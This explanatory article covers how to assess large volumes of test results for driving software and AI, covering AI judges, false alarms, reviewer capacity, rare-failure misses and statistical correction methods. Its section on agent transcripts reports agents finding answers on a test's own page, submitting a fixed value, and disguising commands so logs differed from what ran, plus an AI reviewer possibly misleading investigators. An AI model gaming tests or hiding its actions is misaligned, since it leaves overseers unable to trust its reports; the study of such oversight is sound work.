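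| Judge | Correct at a cut-off of 0.7 | Correct at 0.9 | Ranks a reasonable clip above a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing every clip | 76.7% | 76.7% | 50% |
| Rules alone | 66.9% | 44.0% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 65.7% | 65.3% | 56.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 72.5% | 48.6% |
| DriveJudge, larger version | 80.9% | 84.0% | 78.9% |

A judge that passed every clip would match GPT-5.4's seemingly good result at the lower cut-off. The last column gives the chance that a judge scores a random reasonable clip above a random failure, and GPT-5.4 did no better than guessing on that measure.

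DriveJudge did better by using a vision-language model to select the rules that apply in the situation and ordinary programs to calculate whether the car followed them. For example, it did not apply the lane rule when a car moved into the opposite lane to pass roadworks. It still put about one pair in five in the wrong order. The comparison also favours DriveJudge over the rules, because the researchers trained it on similar clips and chose all the clips for their low rule scores.

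An AI judge may also give a plausible verdict without using the recording. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) tested six open models on driving scenes and found that they relied heavily on language patterns and made confident decisions even with no image. Testers can check whether a judge uses the recording by withholding it and seeing whether the verdicts change.

Language models can also write checks for other programs to run. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies of language models as test oracles. In 65 of them, the model wrote a check, and in 16 it judged the result itself. Only two studies concerned autonomous driving, while 54 concerned general-purpose software.

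| Reported problem | Studies out of 83 | What it could mean for the shuttle (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 60 | The check expects a warning horn that the shuttle doesn't have |
| Weak or missing checks | 38 | Any run in which the shuttle slows down at all passes |
| Sensitivity to wording | 29 | Asking "was this safe?" and "was this dangerous?" gives conflicting verdicts |
| Inconsistent results | 20 | The same recording passes on Monday and fails on Tuesday |
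| Checks that are too strict | 11 | A stop 2 centimetres from the expected point fails |

These figures count the studies that discussed each problem, so they do not show how often the problems occur. Forty-four studies observed hallucination in their own results. Weak checks may be more common than the table suggests, because most studies did not look for them directly. Fifty-two studies compared the model's oracle with a known one, but only 13 planted faults to see whether the oracle detected them.

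Mughal and Bilal recommend asking what a person could cite to defend a verdict. In 35 studies, it was a written description of what the software should do. In 17, it was only the model's own knowledge, so a person would have little to cite if someone disputed the result. In another 17, it was the existing code or its tests. If the shuttle's current software stops half a metre over the line, a check based on that software would count that stop as correct.

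### Errors in recorded failures

Simple automatic checks also make mistakes. DriveFuzz, a program that searches for failures in simulated driving, checks for problems including collisions, red-light violations, lane departures and cars that get stuck. To test these checks, *DriveFuzz* (2022) created situations that were certain to cause each kind of misbehaviour, such as a fast vehicle aimed straight at the car in 100 places. The checks missed only four cases, all because of a known fault in the simulator's lane sensor.

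Ordinary test runs are less clear-cut. In *Bug2Scenario*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) started from 1,000 DriveFuzz runs, of which 169 had at least one recorded failure. They manually audited those 169, found 13 (7.7%) whose labels differed from the original record, and marked 19 (11.2%) as uncertain. They do not report whether the two groups overlap, so between 19 and 32 of the recorded failures had a doubtful label. The audit covered only recorded failures, so it does not show how many failures the checks missed in the other 831 runs.

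Even a correct label describes only the symptom of a fault. Cao and colleagues generated 180 new scenarios to reproduce known failures. The car failed at least one check in 94 of them, but reviewers could confirm the original cause in only 65 of the 180. If the shuttle's engineers repaired a fault and then saw another collision, the label alone would not show whether the repair had failed or they had found a different fault.

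### False alarms and misses

Even a very accurate check produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose the shuttle makes a million runs at its assumed failure rate, so that 100 are real failures. An automatic check catches 95% of the failures and wrongly flags 1% of the good runs:

real failures flagged = 0.95 × 100 = 95

good runs flagged = 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

Someone may have to review all 10,094 flags. About one in 106 is a real failure, and five failures go unflagged. Most flags are false alarms because good runs outnumber failures by almost 10,000 to one.

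The same check's flags would be correct much more often on tests that the team had chosen to be difficult. If 20 of 1,000 such runs failed, it would flag 19 of them and about 10 good runs, so about two-thirds of its flags would be real failures. This assumes that its error rates stay the same, which is optimistic because difficult tests include more near misses.

The flags also give a poor estimate of the failure rate. The check flags 1.0094% of the million runs, about 100 times the true rate of 0.01%. Testers who know both error rates can correct for this:

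failure rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate).

With the right figures, (0.010094 − 0.01)/(0.95 − 0.01) gives 0.0001, or one in 10,000. But if the testers believed the false-alarm rate was 0.9% instead of 1%, they would get about one in 860, nearly 12 times too high. So the correction is of little use unless they know the false-alarm rate extremely precisely.

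Most checks have a threshold that testers can adjust. Suppose the check gives each run a danger score based on the shuttle's speed and its distance from the pedestrian. Suppose also that the scores of good runs and failures form two bell curves of equal width, with averages 3.97 standard deviations apart. With that separation, one threshold gives the error rates above, and other thresholds give the other rows in the table.

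| Threshold (illustrative) | Real failures flagged | Failures missed | Good runs flagged | Flags per real failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 99 | 1 | 49,995 | 506 |
| As above | 95 | 5 | 9,999 | 106 |
| Looser | 81 | 19 | 1,000 | 13 |
| Much looser | 60 | 40 | 100 | 3 |

With the stricter threshold, the check catches four more failures but raises about 40,000 more false alarms. The looser one raises about 9,000 fewer false alarms but misses 14 more failures. Engineers looking for faults might accept the looser threshold, because a fault that causes one missed failure may also cause one that the check catches. It is less suitable for a regulator, because the missed failures would make the shuttle look safer than it is.

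Some researchers first fix an acceptable number of false alarms, then set the threshold to match. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) compares collision detectors this way, so that none appears better just because it raises more alarms.

Reducing both kinds of error requires a better score. For example, the shuttle's check could also use when the software first detected the pedestrian. If this moved the two averages five standard deviations apart, the check could still catch 95 of the 100 failures with only about 400 false alarms.

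## When do test results outrun the people who assess them?

Assessors fall behind when tests create more work than they have time to do. Suppose the tests produce R results a day, a share s of them need a person's judgement, and each judgement takes m minutes. If A assessors each spend w minutes a day on reviews, they are overloaded when

R × s × m > A × w.

Their assessment capacity, the number of results they can judge properly in a day, is A × w / m.

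In the shuttle example, the automatic check flagged 10,094 of a million simulated runs. If reviewing a flagged run takes an assumed ten minutes, ten people each working six hours a day could review 360 a day, or about 3.6% of those flagged. Reviewing them all in one day would take about 280 people.

If the tests repeat daily, the backlog grows by 9,734 flags a day. After 20 working days it would hold almost 195,000, and the ten people would need another 541 working days to clear it even if testing stopped. A team with barely enough capacity also recovers slowly. If a better check cut the daily flags to 340, the team would have time for 20 old ones a day and would take about two years to clear a single leftover batch of 10,094.

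Second opinions reduce capacity further. If two people judge every flag, the team can handle 180 a day. If they disagree on one flag in five and a third person decides, each flag takes an average of 2.2 reviews, and capacity falls to about 164. Reviewers may well disagree, since the fifteen drivers who judged edited road scenes in the *AutoMT* study agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance.

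The team could instead move the check's threshold so that it raised only 360 flags a day. With the two bell curves assumed earlier, the check would then catch about 70 of the 100 real failures instead of 95, so the number of failures the tests reveal would depend on the size of the staff.

### How long does a review take?

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating traffic violations by Tesla cars using the company's Full Self-Driving software. According to Electrek (2026), the investigation covers about 2.88 million vehicles and had documented 80 violations by December 2025. NHTSA asked Tesla to find related incidents in its own records. Tesla's keyword search returned many unrelated items, so people had to read every result.

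NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) records that on 12 January Tesla still had 8,313 records to review and could process about 300 a day. At that rate the review would take 28 days, and Tesla asked for five more weeks. It then had to answer detailed questions about each relevant incident, and expected to get through ten incidents a week. If 1% of the records proved relevant, the detailed answers would take another eight weeks. In March, NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla six more weeks for another part of the request because of the volume of data, and agreed to limit that part to Full Self-Driving.

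Tesla was asking for more time, so it had a reason to describe the work as slow. The memo does not give the number of reviewers, so readers cannot calculate the minutes per record from it. For comparison, Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* cites typical times for checking airport and medical images. The last column of the table applies each pace to the shuttle's flags, assuming the baggage screener works six-hour days.

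| Kind of review | Stated pace | Time for 10,094 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Airport baggage image | 3 to 5 seconds each | One person, about two days |
| Medical X-ray | 30 to 90 seconds each, fewer than 100 a day | One person, more than 100 days |
| Tesla's first sorting of records | About 300 a day | Tesla's team, 34 days |
| Tesla's detailed answers | 10 a week | Tesla's team, about 19 years |

Even at 30 seconds a flag, the shuttle's ten assessors could judge only 7,200 of the day's 10,094 flags. Some flags also take much longer to assess than the average. If 19 flags in 20 take two minutes and the other takes 2 hours 42 minutes, the average is still ten minutes, but the hard cases take up 81% of the time. A team that timed only a few easy reviews would badly overestimate how many flags it could assess.

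### Having enough of the right people

In the formula, all assessors are interchangeable, but some cases need particular knowledge. Suppose the shuttle team receives 360 flags a day, 108 of them about the camera software, and only two of the ten assessors understand that software. Those two can judge 72 flags a day, so 36 camera flags pile up daily even though the team as a whole seems to have enough time.

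The Department of Defense guidebook describes this kind of gap. Experienced military testers may know little about autonomy, while specialists in software and AI may know little about military testing. People from other fields may need to understand both but know neither. The guidebook adds that organisations may divide the work inefficiently. The risks it lists include longer test programmes, missed faults and a transfer of risk to the system's users. It also warns that labelling data accurately takes expertise in the subject, and that manual labelling is often inadequate and slow. Its section on personnel gives no staffing numbers or review times, so it can't replace the ten-minute assumption.

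One US defence office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, independently checks whether new weapons work before troops receive them. The figures here cover all kinds of weapons, not only autonomous ones. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that it had 45 by September. The number of weapons programmes it oversees also fell, from 265 to 173, partly because some had finished testing or been cancelled. The number of programmes per civilian post still rose from about 2.1 to 3.8. Some of those posts are administrative, so the number of programmes per assessor was higher.

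GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the US Congress's spending watchdog, found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and that some were overseeing kinds of weapon they did not know well. The office also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. A letter from Senator Warren's office (2026), which opposes the cuts, quotes the audit as saying that the office lost access while staff were trying to cover for colleagues who had left. In the formula's terms, the office had fewer assessors, each case probably took longer, and for two months some of the assessors' working time was of little use.

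GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes. Its warning that weapons could reach troops with undocumented faults rests largely on what the staff said, and Military Times notes that the audit found no case of this happening. In June 2026 the office was still comparing its workload with its workforce.

Too little capacity to assess results does not always produce a visible backlog. In February 2026, the office's list included only 15 of about 110 projects on a faster route for developing weapons, a route outside its formal mandate. Results from the other projects never enter the office's queue.

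*Safe and Effective* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, proposes changes that could make assessors' work easier. It recommends that the Department of Defense give testers and contractors shared, validated simulation tools, and turn broad principles into measures that testers can check. It also recommends that testers share case studies to build the kind of knowledge they already have about crewed aircraft. Familiar tools could reduce the minutes per review, and clear measures could let software judge more of the results. For the shuttle, halving both the minutes per review and the share of runs that need review would cut the staff required from 280 to 70, still seven times the size of the team.

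### People often miss rare failures

A larger staff helps only if its verdicts are right. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for targets in images somewhat like those baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. About one in 106 of the shuttle's flags is a real failure, which is close to 1%. If assessors missed 30% of the real failures, even 280 people would find only about 67 of the 95 among the flags.

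Psychologists still dispute the cause. Wolfe and colleagues proposed that after many images with no target, people stop searching too early. In 2007, Fleck and Mitroff tested another explanation, that people see the target only after they have pressed the wrong key. They asked 20 people to look for a tool among photographs of other objects. Half the participants could press a key to correct their previous answer.

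| Images that contained a tool | Missed without corrections | Missed with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Before making corrections, the second group had missed 27% of the rarest tools, so people noticed many of their own mistakes within seconds. A review program should therefore let assessors reopen a case. But each group had only ten people, and each person saw 20 of the rarest tools. Fleck and Mitroff also doubted that hasty key presses explain the errors of radiologists, who spend much longer on each image. The same doubt applies to a ten-minute review of a shuttle run.

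*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence to report one, but they could tell targets from other things about as well as when targets were more common. In the shuttle example's bell curves, this means people move the threshold while the distance between the curves stays about the same. They therefore miss more targets but also raise fewer false alarms.

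The shift was larger in experiments that told people after every answer whether they were right, because this kept reminding them how rare targets were. In one experiment on spotting road hazards, rarity made people miss more only when they received this feedback. People who assess test runs seldom learn the right answer immediately, so laboratory figures such as the 30% may be too high for them. Small studies also tended to report larger effects, which could mean that journals published the most striking results. Fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

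Training does not remove the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that the problem also affects radiologists and airport security officers. Some kinds of target are also much rarer than targets in general. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, studied millions of searches in a baggage-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If one unusual fault caused five of the shuttle's 10,094 flags, it would account for 0.05% of them. Players of a phone game have less reason to be careful than safety engineers do, but an assessor could easily come to expect the common failures and overlook the unusual one.

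Having two people judge each flag could make dismissals more trustworthy, but the team would find fewer failures per day. Suppose each assessor misses 30% of real failures. Ten people judging 360 flags a day, each flag once, would see about 3.4 real failures, recognise 2.4 and wrongly dismiss one. If two people judged each flag and their mistakes were independent, both would miss only 9% of failures. The team would then get through 180 flags a day, recognise about 1.5 real failures and wrongly dismiss 0.15.

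But the mistakes may not be independent, because rarity affects both assessors. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including having two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find more of the rare targets. These bursts also produced more false alarms, which would take more of the assessors' time.

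The shuttle team could estimate its miss rate by mixing 50 known failures into a day's reviews. If assessors missed ten, the estimate would be 20%, with a 95% range of about 10% to 34%. But the planted cases would raise the share of failures in that day's 360 reviews from about 1% to about 15%. Assessors might then be more alert than usual, so their miss rate on an ordinary day could be higher than the estimate.

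### Tired assessors and automatic labels

The overload formula also assumes that people judge the last case of the day as carefully as the first. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analysed results from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a coloured letter T among Ls. For some people half the displays contained the T, and for others only 10% did. After a quarter of the displays, the program asked whether they had been thinking about something else. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of the T being rare.

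This is a third explanation for the misses, and it suggests that breaks and varied work might help more than telling people to slow down. But the study did not measure tiredness directly, and it relied on people's own reports of their attention. Its targets were also ten times as common as the shuttle's real failures. An assessor whose attention drifts during a recording can replay it, but first has to notice that they missed something.

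Automatic labels can make assessors less careful. An assessor who has seen many false alarms may start to dismiss flags without looking properly, and one who trusts the program may accept its explanation of a failure without checking the log. Evidence on how much such labels help is mixed at best. According to a research-grant summary on Grantome, AI tools made to assist expert searchers have worked less well in practice than theory predicts. The applicants give this as their reason for doing new research, so it is weaker evidence than a measured result.

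### Reading the records of software agents

When a language model carries out a task over many steps as a software agent, it leaves a record that a person has to read instead of watch. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes such a transcript as containing the instructions, the model's comments and reasoning, its tool use and what the tools returned. The institute increasingly analyses transcripts as well as task scores, because transcripts can reveal problems that would undermine its claims about what a model can do.

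*A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs* (Kirgis, 2025) describes runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares agents on nine sets of tasks. In one, Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 found the answer on the test's own web page. In another, DeepSeek V3 could not open a file it needed and gave a fixed value as its answer. A check of final answers alone would pass the first run, and the second if the value happened to be right. The leaderboard produced 25,000 records, and the researchers ran an automated analysis on 2,184 of them, or about 9%.

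Some records are too long for people to read in full. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, spent six days at OpenAI examining how its agents had behaved in a security incident that July. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. A transcript of one million tokens, roughly 750,000 words, would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute, so three people reading for six hours a day would have finished about two in the six days.

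OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it found by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later added a larger set by searching for traces of a message board that the agents had used. To estimate how much these searches had missed, the investigators randomly sampled 100 of the board's messages and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

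AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading and picked out short passages for people to inspect. The investigators used about $400,000 of free computing credits, roughly $300 per transcript. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. At two minutes a page, reading a thousand pages would take one person 33 hours, nearly a third of the time that the three people had between them.

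The investigators tried to check this work, but the passages were hard to understand without the surrounding text, so they often had to rely on the AI agents' conclusions. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators took a while to notice some of these errors. They also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which could make deceptive behaviour look innocent. The same model had taken part in the incident, so they could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately, although they saw no specific case of this.

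The records were not fully reliable either. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents disguised some of their commands, so the record showed a different command from the one that ran. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot, but a more skilful disguise would have been harder to find.

Wijk and colleagues believe that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the AI agents' errors, but they also say that an investigation like theirs would have been impossible in the time available without AI. Small samples can answer some questions, but only roughly. In a random sample of 30 agents' records, nine agents had received work passed down from one coordinating agent, so the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%.

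Checking AI summaries thoroughly would also take a long time. If people found no mistakes in 30 randomly chosen summaries, the 3/n rule would still allow an error rate of up to 10%, or 130 of the 1,300 transcripts. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 300 checks without a mistake. Checking only the passages that a summary quotes would be quick but would not reveal omissions. Reading 300 transcripts in full would take about 15,000 hours at the pace assumed above, or about 50 weeks for ten people working six hours every weekday.

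## Which results should people examine?

The shuttle team can review only 360 of its 10,094 flagged runs, 95 of which are real failures. A random 360 would include about three of those failures, while the 360 with the highest danger scores would include about 70. Finding 70 by random choice would take about 7,400 reviews, or 21 days.

The 25 failures further down the list may not be the least important. The danger score measures speed and distance, so all 25 could come from one fault that makes the shuttle roll slowly towards people.

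### What each ranking neglects

| Order of review | What comes first | What it neglects (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing in particular | Most failures, if they are rare |
| Severity | The fastest or closest encounters | A stop slightly over the line that happens on every wet day |
| Uncertainty | Runs with borderline scores | A child whom the software labels a post with 99% probability |
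| Novelty | Runs unlike earlier ones | A common fault in ordinary conditions |

In simulation, the most severe event on a list may be a simulator error, such as a pedestrian who appears inside the shuttle. Simulator errors outnumbered genuine events in the WM-Cov study.

Researchers have compared uncertainty and novelty mainly on neural networks that classify images or text, where people have time to label only some of the inputs. *DeepGini* (2019) ranks inputs by 1 − Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is the probability that the network assigns to class i. If the shuttle's camera software gives "pedestrian" and "post" 50% each, the score is 0.5. If it gives "post" 98% and "pedestrian" 2%, the score is 0.04, so the image ranks near the bottom even if it shows a pedestrian.

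Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, repeated the comparison with 32,200 trained networks. DeepGini did better than neuron coverage and surprise (a measure of how far a network's internal activity departs from its activity on the training data). Ranking inputs by the probability of the network's chosen class is even simpler than DeepGini and worked just as well. Researchers have kept adding alternatives. For example, *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) uses differences between versions of a network saved during training.

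In a newer comparison, *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 23 earlier methods on images and text. Their main score is higher when a ranking puts the network's errors earlier, and a random order averages 50. The table gives the results for photographs of house numbers.

| Ranking method | Clean photographs | Corrupted photographs | Half altered to fool the network |
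|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty (DeepGini) | 88.7 | 87.8 | 50.3 |
| Neuron coverage | 67.0 | 69.4 | 69.4 |
| Surprise, best version | 53.7 | 52.4 | 51.3 |
| DuFP, the researchers' own method | 90.9 | 90.0 | 65.8 |

Uncertainty worked well except on deliberately altered photographs, where it did no better than a random order. Scores in the last column are lower partly because errors are more common there. If half the inputs cause errors, even a perfect ranking scores only 75. Neuron coverage did best in that column but scored 32 on clean pictures of clothes, much worse than a random order.

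DuFP combines two scores: how close the network came to predicting another class, and how far the input lies from training examples of the class it predicted. DuFP ranked first in 14 of the 18 set-ups and second in the other four. The other recent methods were not consistently better than simple uncertainty scores, although most need more computing. DuFP's inventors ran the comparison, so its ranking needs independent confirmation.

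A run can also pass despite a network's error because, as Weiss and Tonella note, the rest of the system may compensate for it. For example, the run passes if the shuttle's software labels a pedestrian as a cyclist but still stops.

### Grouping similar failures

Any ranking can put many nearly identical failures at the top of the list. If 50 of the 70 failures show someone stepping out from behind the same parked van, the engineers learn little from the fiftieth. To avoid this, a program can describe each failure by a set of features and group similar ones, so that people review only a few from each group.

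*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) searches for collisions on a simulated two-lane highway. It trains one car to provoke collisions with the car under test, then varies the starting positions and speeds. It counts a collision only if the provoking car left a safe distance when it began its manoeuvre, so that the tested car had time to react.

To remove duplicates, the program compares collisions by the two cars' relative positions and speeds over the last eight steps before impact. If two collisions are similar enough, it keeps only one. The researchers set the limit for similarity using about 100 scenarios that they had compared by hand.

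To group the failures, the program compares sequences of events instead of exact positions. One collision might become the sequence "cuts in, nothing, brakes, brakes, collision" and another "cuts in, brakes, brakes, collision". Deleting "nothing" from the first makes the two identical, so the distance between them is 1. The program links each failure to its nearest neighbours and gives each link the weight 1/(1 + distance). The Leiden algorithm then looks for groups with strong links inside them and weak links to the rest.

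Grouping the failures reduced about 200 different failures for each of two driving programs to about 12 patterns. The researchers watched videos from the groups and found cars that changed lanes into a neighbouring vehicle, failed to brake for a slowing car, or cut in too closely. The number of patterns depends partly on the grouping settings, which the researchers chose to reproduce a hand-sorted set of seven groups. Their scenes had only two vehicles, so eight kinds of event were enough to describe them. A crossing with pedestrians, cyclists and parked vans would need many more.

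The Leiden algorithm puts every failure into a group. The researchers prefer this because other methods often leave many outliers for people to inspect. But an outlier may be the shuttle team's only recording of a rare fault, so the team should save a few reviews for the failures that fit their groups worst.

Failures grouped by visible events can also have different causes. Suppose that in 40 failures the shuttle brakes too late for someone behind a van. In 30 of them the camera software detected the person late, and in the other 10 the control computer delayed the braking command. The videos look the same. If the engineers review three at random, there is a 41% chance that all three have the camera fault. If they review ten, the chance that all ten have it falls to 4%.

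The team can check more quickly by using the internal logs to plot the time from detection to braking for all 40 runs. The ten runs with the computer fault should differ clearly from the other 30. The team can also repair the camera software and simulate all 40 runs again. If ten still fail, the failures in the group had a second cause, or the repair was incomplete.

Dismissing a whole group of flags is riskier than studying a group of confirmed failures. Suppose the 10,094 flags form 120 groups of about 84, and the team reviews three from each at random. If a group contains eight real failures and 76 false alarms, all three reviewed flags have a 74% chance of being false alarms. The team would then close the group and miss all eight failures.

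### Runs that no check flagged

Sorting the flags cannot reveal a failure that the check missed, such as the shuttle that creeps towards an elderly man while keeping the required distance. People therefore have to review some of the 989,906 runs without a flag.

Such an audit gives little information about rare misses. If the team used all 360 reviews on randomly chosen unflagged runs and found no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate among unflagged runs would still be about 0.83%, or roughly 8,200 missed failures. This example has only five, and the team would need about 198,000 reviews to find one of them on average.

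An audit is much better at exposing a common problem that the flags miss. Suppose the testers' assumptions are wrong and the shuttle pressures pedestrians in 1% of unflagged runs. If the team audited 60 of these runs at random each day, it would have a 45% chance of seeing the behaviour on the first day and a 95% chance within five days. It could then write a rule to detect the behaviour and apply it to every stored log.

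With the audits, the team would find only slightly fewer failures among the flagged results. Under the danger score assumed earlier, the top 300 flags contain about 68 real failures, compared with 70 in the top 360.

### Correcting many automatic verdicts with a few reviews

Human reviews can also correct a failure rate based on automatic verdicts. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a large set of N cases that have only an automatic verdict f with n cases that also have a trusted verdict Y. If 1 stands for a failure and 0 for a pass, the estimated failure rate is

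(1/N) Σ f(X̃ⱼ) − (1/n) Σ (f(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ),

where X̃ⱼ are the cases in the large set and Xᵢ those that people judged. The first part is the failure rate according to the check. The second part, called the rectifier, is the amount by which the check overstates the rate in the cases that people judged. The earlier correction of simulated results with live tests works the same way.

In an invented example, the check fails 3,000 of 20,000 difficult runs, or 15%. People then judge another 360 runs, chosen at random from the same conditions. The check fails 54 of these. People overturn 18 of those verdicts and find nine failures that the check passed, which leaves 45 failures. The check therefore overstated the failure rate in this sample by 9/360, or 2.5 percentage points. Subtracting that from 15% gives a corrected estimate of 12.5%.

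The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(σ²(f−Y)/n + σ²(f)/N),

where σ²(f−Y) is the variance of the check's errors and σ²(f) the variance of its verdicts. Here it is 2.9 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for the 360 human verdicts alone. The team would need about 510 reviews to get the same precision without the check. If it simply trusted the 20,000 automatic verdicts, it would report 15% with a margin of 0.5 points, which looks much more precise but excludes 12.5%.

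*PPI++* (2023) refines this method by adjusting how much the automatic verdicts count. A weight of 0 uses only human verdicts, and a weight of 1 gives the original formula. In this example the best weight is about 0.6, which cuts the margin to 2.5 points. For a margin of 2 points, the team would need about 570 human reviews with *PPI++*, or 1,050 with human verdicts alone. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that people who assume automatic verdicts are correct when planning a study will collect too few human verdicts.

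These methods cannot measure the shuttle's failure rate in ordinary service. If people reviewed 360 random runs from the original million, they would find about four false alarms on average and would have a 96% chance of finding no failures. They could estimate the check's false-alarm rate only to within about one percentage point, which is 100 times the assumed failure rate.

In experiments, the savings have been useful but moderate. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested SureSim, the method mentioned earlier, on a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items. SureSim treats simulated results as the automatic verdicts. With 60 objects tested both in reality and in simulation, and up to 700 more in simulation only, it saved over 25% of the real trials.

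Results from older software can also make estimates for new software more precise. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) used 200 evaluated scenes for the newest version of a driving program and 1,000 for each of five earlier versions. Training a model on the old results to predict the new ones cut the variance of the estimate by 38.4%, equivalent to having about 325 scenes instead of 200. The experiment used simulated driving in place of real driving.

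The corrected estimate is unbiased only under certain conditions:

- The reviewed runs and the larger set both come from the conditions whose failure rate the team wants to know. In *X4Val*, the old results only trained the predictor, and the estimate itself used scenes from the target conditions.
- The team does not tune the check on the same reviews that it uses for the correction. It can split the reviews into parts and correct each part with a check tuned on the others.
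- The human verdicts are right. If reviewers missed 30% of the failures in the example, the 45 they found would mean about 64, and the true rate would be nearer 18% than 12.5%.

### Giving some runs a higher chance of review

The team can get more from its reviews by concentrating on runs where the check is likely to be wrong. But the plain average of those runs would be misleading, like the share of failures in a search. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, avoid this by drawing cases at random with unequal chances and weighting the results:

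R̂ = (1/M) Σ vₘLₘ, with

vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1].

Here M is the number of reviews, N is the number of available runs, and qₘ is the probability with which the run reviewed at step m was chosen. For a failure rate, Lₘ is 1 if that run failed and 0 if it passed. If every remaining run is equally likely to be chosen at each step, the term in square brackets is zero, all the weights are 1, and the formula gives an ordinary average. With 10,000 runs and 100 reviews, if the first run chosen was five times as likely to be picked as it would be under equal chances, its weight is about 0.21. This method is importance sampling, adapted to drawing from a fixed list without repeats.

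Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combine unequal chances with automatic verdicts. Their estimate is

(1/N) Σ [f(Xᵢ) + (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ)) × ξᵢ/π(Xᵢ)],

where π(Xᵢ) is the chance of reviewing run i, and ξᵢ is 1 if people reviewed it and 0 if they did not. Each correction counts for 1/π runs. As in importance sampling, the chance must be above zero wherever the check could be wrong. If every run has the same chance, the formula becomes prediction-powered inference.

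Suppose 3,000 of the 20,000 difficult runs have borderline scores. The team reviews 180 of these and 180 of the other 17,000. Among the borderline runs, reviewers reject 48 of the failures the check reported and find 24 it missed, so it overcounted by 24. Each reviewed run represents about 16.7 borderline runs, which makes the overcount about 400 for the whole group. Among the other runs, reviewers reject two failures and find one, an overcount of one, which represents about 94 runs. Correcting the check's original count of 3,000 failures gives 3,000 − 400 − 94 = 2,506. This is again about 12.5% of the difficult runs, but the margin of error falls from 2.9 points to 2.2.

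That gain depends on the check's mistakes being concentrated among runs with borderline scores. If the same number of mistakes were spread evenly over all the runs, focusing on borderline runs would make the estimate worse.

| How the team chooses 360 runs (illustrative) | Margin if most mistakes are borderline | Margin if mistakes are spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 2.9 points | 2.9 points |
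| Half from the borderline runs | 2.2 points | 3.5 points |
| Halfway between the two | 2.3 points | 3.0 points |

Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, found this problem in data from a US post-election survey. Their model was trained on few examples and gave poor uncertainty scores, so choosing people by those scores produced a noisier estimate than choosing them uniformly at random. Mixing the two methods, in proportions based on how good the scores appeared to be, did better than either alone.

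*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) applies active testing to tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. The method typically reduced the error of the estimate by 25% to 50% compared with choosing test cases at random. A small language model could choose the test cases for a model ten times its size, which reduces the computation needed. The method did badly in one case, which the researchers traced to many wrong labels in the data. The shuttle team faces a similar risk, because one wrong human verdict on a run without a borderline score would shift its estimate by 94 runs.

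They also devised a way to estimate the error from a single round of testing, since teams don't normally repeat the test. Their approximate 95% intervals contained the true error 88% of the time, so they are somewhat too narrow.

### Using results to choose the next tests

A team can also reduce the number of results to review by running fewer uninformative tests. The Department of Defense recommends a repeating cycle that begins with large, cheap batches of tests on single AI components, such as a camera and its detection software. The results show where the component works easily, where it fails, and where the outcome is in doubt. Testers then drop the uninformative conditions and save the slow, accurate tests for the conditions of "maximum value".

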